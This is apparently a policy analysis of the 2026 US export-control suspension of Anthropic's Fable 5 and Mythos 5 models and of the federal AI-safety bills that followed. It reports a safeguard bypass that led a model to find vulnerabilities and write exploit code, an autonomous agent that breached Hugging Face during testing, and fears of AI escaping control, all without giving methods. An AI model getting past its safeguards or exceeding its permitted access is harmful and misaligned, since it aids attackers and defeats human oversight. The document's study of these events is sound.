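Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. According to sources in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy had first mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else. A source quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

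On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and it did not. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, which News Times published as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

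The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, pointed out that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

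### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's side publicly, writing that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic had already given its side on the night of 12 June in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Much of the rest of the public account comes from unnamed people quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

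| Question | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic failed to honour the executive order | The government explicitly approved it |
| What did the bypass unlock? | The full hacking abilities of the stronger model | A few minor flaws, already known |
| What did officials ask for? | A fix or a withdrawal | Withdrawal within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
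| How did Anthropic respond? | It refused, and dismissed the problem | It never refused to fix anything |

These accounts are partly consistent. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable when officials asked, but it did not necessarily refuse to repair the model. Its complaint about missing details seems fair for the first call and the letter. The complaint is less convincing for the whole day, because Cai and Haslett report that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, and the company's statement that night described a demonstration it had reviewed.

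The claim of explicit approval is also uncertain. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had announced its plans to the government several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But it is hard to see how a company could violate a voluntary framework that agencies had not yet designed. Fox Business reports that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the order's first test case, so they may have expected more cooperation than the order required.

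Other reported motives are less well supported. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the bypass and the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for export controls before Fable's release, after Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. If that is right, Amazon's warning may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites another official who said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

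Each reason implies a different condition for lifting the controls: a repaired safeguard, a more reliable list of partners, or better-protected government computers. The letter named none of them, so Anthropic could not tell from it what would bring the models back.

Some people suspected that the June order was revenge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ruled in the Pentagon case that the government could not impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's criticism of the government's views. That ruling is a reason to look closely at the June order, although it did not concern the order. Officials who dislike a company can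 also still be right that its product is dangerous.

### How the suspension ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Mythos 5 was still available only to certain American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed its other partners.

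Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first fixes. Anthropic, however, reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still let one technique through.

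The controls ended conditionally. Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on future releases, and Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

### What the evidence showed

The public evidence concerned a capability and a weakness in a safeguard, and did not include an attack. Amazon's researchers used the bypass to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. Its Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit, including some much weaker than Fable.

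If these results are right, the marginal risk of what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero. They do not show how much more an attacker could have obtained the same way. Fable's safeguards restricted a model that was better at hacking than any other, and someone who gets past them on an easy task might also do so on a hard one. Anthropic says the technique gave no access to this greater hacking ability, while officials say it gave full access. The government says it ran its own tests, and publishing even a summary of them would have helped settle the disagreement.

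Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Her opinion is useful because few outsiders had read the report, although she got the report from Anthropic.

The dispute about other models matters because it affects how much harm the order could prevent. Suppose the suspension cost $1 billion, including the harm to defenders who lost the models, and the feared attack would do $200 billion of damage. Preventing 30% of that damage would justify the suspension if the attack was more than 1.7% likely. If attackers could do nearly as well with other models, the suspension might prevent only 1% of the damage, and the attack would have to be more than 50% likely to justify it.

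*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a choice between controlling what a model adds beyond other models and controlling any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence relies on the first approach. The second is easier for officials to apply because they don't need to know what every other model can do, but it could cover almost every frontier model. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. The official seems to be applying the first approach to the underlying model rather than to what the bypass had revealed.

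The developer usually holds the private evidence, but in this case three parties did. Outsiders could not compare Amazon's report, the government's test results, and Anthropic's records of how people had used Fable.

### Who had to prove what

The letter made clear only two of the five parts of a burden of proof, the decision-maker and the default. Anthropic had been able to offer the models unless somebody stopped it, but now it needed the Commerce Department's permission. The government did not have to show its evidence to anyone outside government before acting, while Anthropic had to produce a fix and persuade several agencies that it worked.

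Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, because the law did not require them to review this kind of letter.

The most serious problem was the lack of a standard of proof. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from a group of security researchers, accepts that governments may regulate AI but argues that no frontier model could meet a standard of perfect resistance to bypasses. Officials evidently accepted a lower standard, since they lifted the controls after a fix that stops one technique most of the time. But other developers could not tell from that decision how good their own safeguards had to be.

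Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, but a regulator that adopted them would still need its own staff to do the scoring, because a developer has an interest in giving its own failures low scores.

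### Export controls as the instrument

The Commerce Department cited a power over emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown writes that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for that concern, but it finds no precedent for using the rule against all foreigners worldwide.

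It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A customer abroad sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers, but never receives the model. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. One possible reply is that foreigners could use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because existing rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it. By contrast, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal framework plausible on its face, but says a ban on all foreign access depended on disputed facts about the safeguards. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

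Whether or not it was legal, the ban was poorly targeted. Because it was based on nationality, it did not separate criminals from defenders, and it shut out some of the engineers who might have repaired the safeguards. Applying it to Mythos 5 made little sense as a response to the bypass, since only selected partners had that model and it had fewer safeguards to bypass. Doubts about those partners would have been a better reason to include it, and may have been the actual one.

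*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that even a sound technical case needed a better process. It proposes an agency that could check a specific claim within 72 hours and then impose a temporary measure suited to the danger, such as a patch for a narrow bypass or restricted access for a more serious one. The government would bear the burden of proof, and the measure would lapse unless the government issued a written decision within 30 days. Three days is still a long time if an attack is under way, but in June that deadline would have required the agency to check Amazon's claim well before the models came back. Such an agency would need a new law, the subject of later bills on blocking models.

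### What can be said for speed

The best argument for acting at once is that a government cannot take back a capability after it has spread, so proof may come too late. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this too easily. But the argument applies more strongly to published weights than to Fable, which stayed on Anthropic's servers. Leaving Fable on for another two days would have risked attacks and perhaps some copying in that time, but Anthropic could still have switched it off afterwards. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the administration was right that such models need regulation, but that he did not know whether this problem needed a fix within half a day.

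The episode showed that the government could stop a hosted model about a day after a warning reached the Treasury secretary. In the earlier two-period example, an ability like that makes early release much safer. But the government has this ability only when the developer is subject to American law. The order could not stop Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws.

Switching the models back on was also easy, so the order was far easier to reverse than publishing a model would have been. It still had some effects that could not be undone. Customers lost weeks of access, and French politicians cited the shutdown as a reason not to depend on American AI. According to Nolan, the policy analyst Ben Murphy warned that the order might make developers less open with the government. A company that expects its product to be taken off the market after a bypass is reported has less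 reason to look for bypasses or to tell officials about them.

The controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, but the threat of similar ones remains and makes the 30-day review less voluntary than the executive order's text suggests. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners in late June at the government's request, but said this should not become the long-term default. In July Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the order's pathway.

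### Why the lack of a disaster settles nothing

Nobody has publicly reported a serious attack that used the bypass, but that is almost equally likely whether the order worked or there was never any danger. Suppose the danger was real, and that leaving the models on until July would have carried a 5% chance of a major attack, which the order reduced to 1%. The chance of no attack was then 99%, compared with 100% if there was no danger. Without the order, there would still have been a 95% chance of no attack, and critics could have cited that outcome as proof that no order was necessary.

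The months since July are also weak evidence about the order, because Fable returned with a new classifier. The three days before the order are more informative, because the bypass worked then and Anthropic was keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days. Searching those records could show whether anyone else had used the bypass, and for what. Together with the government's test results, the findings would be much better evidence about the order than the absence of a disaster.

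## How AI companies and governments argue over the burden of proof

A law written in advance could have specified what Anthropic and the Commerce Department each had to prove in June. Legislators had been trying to write such a law since 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener.

SB 1047 let the developer of a very large model make the first decision about whether to release it, without an official's approval. The developer first had to assess whether the model could cause, or help someone cause, a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. The state's attorney general could sue a company that broke the law, but could generally seek penalties only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

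Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, so it would cover harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small ones. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities, but he did not require demonstrated harm and wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The experts he asked for advice produced the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which led to the disclosure rules of SB 53. Newsom did not say how much empirical evidence would justify a stricter law.

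### The federal proposals

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, but it had several proposals to choose from. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the oldest, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals in June 2026. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

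In September the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating another bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. In October Politico obtained a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the bill's terms.

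| Proposal | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developer hands over its model and data for testing | Department of Energy | None, since the tests have no pass mark | No release unless the developer takes part |
| OpenAI's proposal | Developer produces risk evaluations and undergoes audits | Outside auditors and government buyers | Depends on test methods that do not yet exist | Federal contracts depend on compliance |
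| Anthropic's framework | Developer produces tests and an outside review; agency shows a violation | The public and the agency, or a court | Missing or unsound evaluation, or a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Sale continues until the agency or a court acts |
| FRONTIER Act | Largest developers open their records; commerce secretary justifies any emergency order | Licensed verifier; the secretary or a hearing officer | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for an order, "adequate evidence" of imminent catastrophic risk | Sale continues unless the secretary suspends it |
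| Senate talks | Developer shows that it takes reasonable precautions | Commerce secretary | "Reasonable", not yet defined | Sale continues unless the government blocks it |
| AEGIS draft | Commerce Department shows the danger | Federal judge in Washington | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a set size | Sale continues until the judge halts it |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require AI developers to provide evidence about their models, but not to convince anyone that the models are safe. A developer would have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would then test the model and write a report, but the developer could still sell the model even if it did terribly. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Hawley wanted the tests to inform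 Congress and the public. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, and the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

This is a sensible order of work for a government that knows little, but the bill's definition of what to measure is too loose. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, even a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asks for 200. Unless the testers separated such failures from dangerous ones, Congress would learn very little from their figures. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to committee nine months earlier.

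Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government could also block some models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. AEGIS would instead make the government go to court first. Because lawsuits take time, the company would bear the losses from the delay under the Senate proposal, while the public would bear the risk under AEGIS until a judge decided.

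### The FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, every company that has trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model would count as serious incidents even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would close the largest gap in the state laws. The heaviest duties would fall on companies that in three years had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards were good enough and to report at least every six months.

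A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the probability and the size of each. A model can pass this test even if the company left out a cheap safeguard. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $50 billion and carry a 10% chance of a $200 billion disaster. It passes, because the expected loss is $20 billion. But if a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, it would cut the expected loss by $10 billion, and a company that left it out would be careless.

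That company would breach a duty to take reasonable precautions, but such a duty could also allow a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. If a model brings benefits of only $5 billion and still carries a 5% chance of the same disaster after every reasonable precaution, the expected loss is $10 billion, and society would be better off without it. A law could apply both tests by requiring a developer to take every worthwhile precaution and then show that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

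A company that failed the FRONTIER Act's test would have to describe how it had responded or planned to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but it would not necessarily have to strengthen its safeguards. The bill sets penalties for not answering but none for leaving the safeguards inadequate. The Commerce Department could partly fill this gap through the minimum requirements it would write for the safety frameworks that developers have to follow.

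The government's strongest power would be an emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model on a preliminary view that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk of an incident as large as those in the state laws' definition. The incident would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The secretary would normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too close.

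The order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it.

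The secretary's burden is lighter than it looks because the bill does not define "adequate" and would let the secretary decide the case or choose the officer who hears it. Courts could not review the first order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. They could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this procedure, Anthropic would have known in June what would end its suspension, but it might not have got its models back sooner, since the secretary could take 30 days to decide after a request for a hearing.

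The sponsors have since diverged over which state laws the bill should override. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

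### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

Under AEGIS, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the law would forbid every other part of the government to suspend one.

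Neither "foreseeable" nor "imminent" specifies how likely a harm must be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that criminals will use the flaw-finding model for a $2 billion attack this week, and a 10% chance of a $200 billion attack within two years. The expected loss from the second danger is a thousand times as large, but only the first is clearly imminent. Requiring imminence makes sense for an emergency power if officials have a slower way to deal with distant dangers. AEGIS would give them evaluations and disclosures, but apparently no way to block a model until the danger was close.

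The size limits could also exclude serious harm. An attack on one hospital that killed 20 patients and cost $100 million would fall below both. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft mirrors language in SB 53, which counts the damage from a single incident. If AEGIS counts the same way, 100 separate attacks costing $50 million each would not qualify, despite doing $5 billion of damage in total. The attacks that AI made more common in autumn 2026 were mostly ordinary ones like these.

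Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represents the proposals in its June framework, but the framework offered governments broader options. One was to let an agency ban a developer from releasing more models if the developer had not completed its risk reports or had not given an outside evaluator enough time and access. A developer could then be blocked for failing to produce evidence. As reported, AEGIS would let the government stop a model only after showing that it was dangerous, which is harder if the evidence is missing. The framework did, however, suggest court approval as one possible safeguard against abuse of the agency's power.

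The June suspension is the best argument for such a safeguard, though it also gives Anthropic an obvious interest in the draft. A judge would have made officials explain what the bypass unlocked and what they wanted Anthropic to repair, and would have been more independent than a hearing officer chosen by the commerce secretary. Judges can act within days or even hours in an emergency, so the delay need not be long, but they would need technical advice and access to evidence that the developer mostly holds.

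AEGIS would rely on outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, for much of that evidence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment, so one that found the danger in the second week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait more than a month to report it. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by starting the 72 hours when the verifier concludes that the danger exists.

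Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the radical optionality strategy, called AEGIS "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Many Democrats object to AEGIS because it would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic's framework would allow this only in return for an equally strong federal law. It is doubtful that AEGIS meets that condition, given what the draft seems to leave out, though Anthropic can argue that it does.

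The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident disclosed so far has done $1 billion of damage or killed many people. A judge might still have been able to halt a model under AEGIS, because the test concerns risk. But a judge who has never seen such a disaster may demand very strong evidence that one is close, and the draft's wording would allow that.

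### Whether existing tools already allow the harm

Companies often argue that a model adds little danger because people can already get the same help elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act accepts part of this argument. It does not count the risk from information that people can find in much the same form in a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A chatbot that repeated a chemistry textbook would therefore not create a catastrophic risk under the bill.

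The baseline is well chosen, because a developer could not excuse each new model by pointing to the previous one. Anthropic's defence in June, that rival models could find the same flaws, would not qualify for this exclusion. But another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a company's lawyers could argue that help from a free rival model is publicly available.

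The exclusion also covers only information. Unlike a library of books on hacking, an AI agent that breaks into a network does the work for the attacker. For agents, the regulator has to estimate the marginal risk some other way. When a company says its model adds no risk, officials could give the same task to the model, an older program and a skilled person with a search engine. That would be far better than waiting to see what criminals do.

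### Regulating uses instead of models

In his veto message, Newsom also criticized SB 1047 for ignoring whether a model would be used in a risky setting. On this view, a government should regulate the hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients or the bank that uses it to refuse loans, not the underlying model, because a rule on the model would also burden its many harmless uses.

The argument works well when the user is known and wants to obey the law, as with a hospital, which could lose its licence and has records that an inspector can read. It works badly for criminals. Using the flaw-finding model to break into a network is already illegal, and a second law against it would deter few of them. If the police cannot find the attackers, a safeguard in the model may be the only restriction that affects them, though even that may fail if the model is openly published.

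A model can also cause harm before it has any outside users. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the breach that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act also applies to internal use.

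The two kinds of rule can work together. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how people and businesses use AI, while the federal government would deal with catastrophic risks from the models themselves. This division is reasonable if the federal government handles those risks effectively.

### Whether lawsuits and self-policing are enough

In May 2026 Lyons proposed self-policing backed by lawsuits, and President Trump has since taken a similar position. On 14 September he said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, suggesting he would not sign a new law, according to Reuters.

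Self-policing has advantages. Developers know their models, can change a safeguard in an afternoon and would suffer badly from a disaster that customers blamed on them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when no law required it to. But one company's restraint does not bind its competitors. Suppose two developers each need three more months to make a new model safe. If both wait, neither loses business to the other, but a company that releases its model now will take $2 billion of business from one that waits. Each earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone waited.

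Some company leaders seem to think they can't slow down alone without falling behind their competitors. In September several of them, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, publicly called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei feared that AI agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. A rule that applied to every developer would let each slow down without losing its place. The White House Accord applies to several developers but is voluntary.

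Critics of self-policing sometimes choose weak evidence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why technology companies need binding laws. The Senate had questioned him over a scandal involving national security and chip sales to China. That is a serious matter, but it is little evidence of whether AI developers test their models honestly. A coalition letter of 16 September, published by ARI (2026), makes the stronger point that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. OpenAI's late report of the Medicare breach is a good example.

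Lawsuits cannot replace regulation in advance when the damage would exceed what a company could pay. Even for smaller harms, it may be unclear whom a victim can sue when an AI agent acts on its own. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would create new grounds for suing the operators and developers of agents that hack into computers. Lyons could support such bills, since he relies on lawsuits as a backstop. But the need for them makes it harder to argue that existing law is enough.

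The FRONTIER Act would limit lawsuits against the licensed verifiers that approve AI models. If an approved model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue its verifier only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors may have feared that nobody would verify models otherwise. A verifier could still lose its licence if models it approved had inadequate safeguards, so its main incentive to be careful would have to be the threat of losing future business rather than the threat of damages.

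### Small companies and established ones

Most of the proposals exempt smaller developers from the main duties, which answers the complaint that fixed costs favour large companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the act focused on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If a verifier cost $30 million a year, a company that had spent $10 billion on AI in three years would pay less than 1% of that sum for one, and an exempt start-up would pay nothing.

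Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most and may lead some to withdraw from a state altogether (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. This is a real problem for companies that serve the general public, but the state laws on catastrophic risk share most of their wording and apply to very few developers.

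Exemptions can become too generous as training gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to train a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview with a tenth of the computing power, the department could not cover them until Congress passed a new law. Letting the department lower the thresholds too, or use a test of capability, would be safer. Anthropic has suggested that a capability threshold may make sense as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

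### Competition with China

Representative Erin Houchin supported the draft that became the basis for the FRONTIER Act because she did not want the United States to "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Her argument supports one national law over many state laws, but doesn't justify having no law. Thune, the Senate Republican leader, told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without harming America's position in the AI race.

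Some rules would slow American developers more than others. The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so in ordinary times its main burden would be paperwork and staffing. A first emergency order followed by one final order could keep a model off the market for about four and a half months. That might seriously hurt its developer, but American competitors could continue their work.

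The objection is much stronger against a general pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. The bill would reverse the default for the whole industry, while Chinese developers could continue. Supporters of a pause would have to argue that the danger is great enough to justify losing some of the lead over China, or that China would agree to stop too.

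Some safety rules would help the United States keep its lead over China in AI. A foreign government that steals a model's weights gets the results of years of American research at little cost. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their weights from outsiders and their own staff, and to test those protections regularly. A company may underinvest in security because the country bears part of the loss from a theft, so even someone who cares only about competition with China has a reason to support this rule.

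### Who knows enough to write the rules

Developers generally understand their models better than officials do, and some people infer that developers should set the standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's June proposal because the proposal's main requirements, including risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. If the company that makes the models has not worked out how to run the tests a law would require, a new government office will find it at least as hard.

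But this also means that developers know less than those making the argument assume. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do. The most important decision in a safety standard is how much risk is acceptable, which is not a technical question. A developer's engineers can measure how often a safeguard fails, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger hospital patients should accept so that other people can have a better model.

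The proposals divide the work of testing differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, organisations that want to become verifiers would propose their own tests, and the Commerce Department would license those whose plans it found adequate. The government would set the standard without having to invent every method. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the government run tests itself and learn from them. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have given the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year for three years. That is a useful sum, but only about 3% of what a company must spend each year to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

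A law also needs a default in case the methods are not ready. The FRONTIER Act gives the largest developers at least a year after the first capable verifier gets its licence before they must undergo these assessments. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. A better default would require something simpler in the meantime, such as an outside review of the developer's own risk report. METR has already carried out such reviews at Anthropic.

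### Divisions among companies and governments

Companies share warnings about AI but disagree about the remedy. Anthropic wants a legal power to block models, subject to a narrow test in court. OpenAI's proposal relies on evaluations, audits and federal purchasing. Schruers's association, which represents many kinds of technology company, wants a single national standard above all. A company's position can also change with its circumstances. Anthropic backed SB 53 in September 2025 because Washington was too slow, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, but 13 months later it was proposing to replace such laws with a federal one.

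The dispute over state laws also crosses party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders but opposes a broad ban on state rules. He said of a proposed three-year ban that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have no end date. Lieu, a Democrat, accepts that federal rules could replace state ones, but only as a minimum that states may exceed.

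President Trump's position shifted during the autumn, but he did not come to support a law. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

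Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, by contrast, called on nations on 30 November to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to win agreement on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. But he indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, neither leader is asking his legislature to make developers prove that their models are safe.

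Congress might act without the president's support. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take control in January. Any bill Congress has not passed by then will have to start again. If Trump vetoed a new one, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override the veto. On 4 December AP reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the core of a bill, or on whether it should override state laws.
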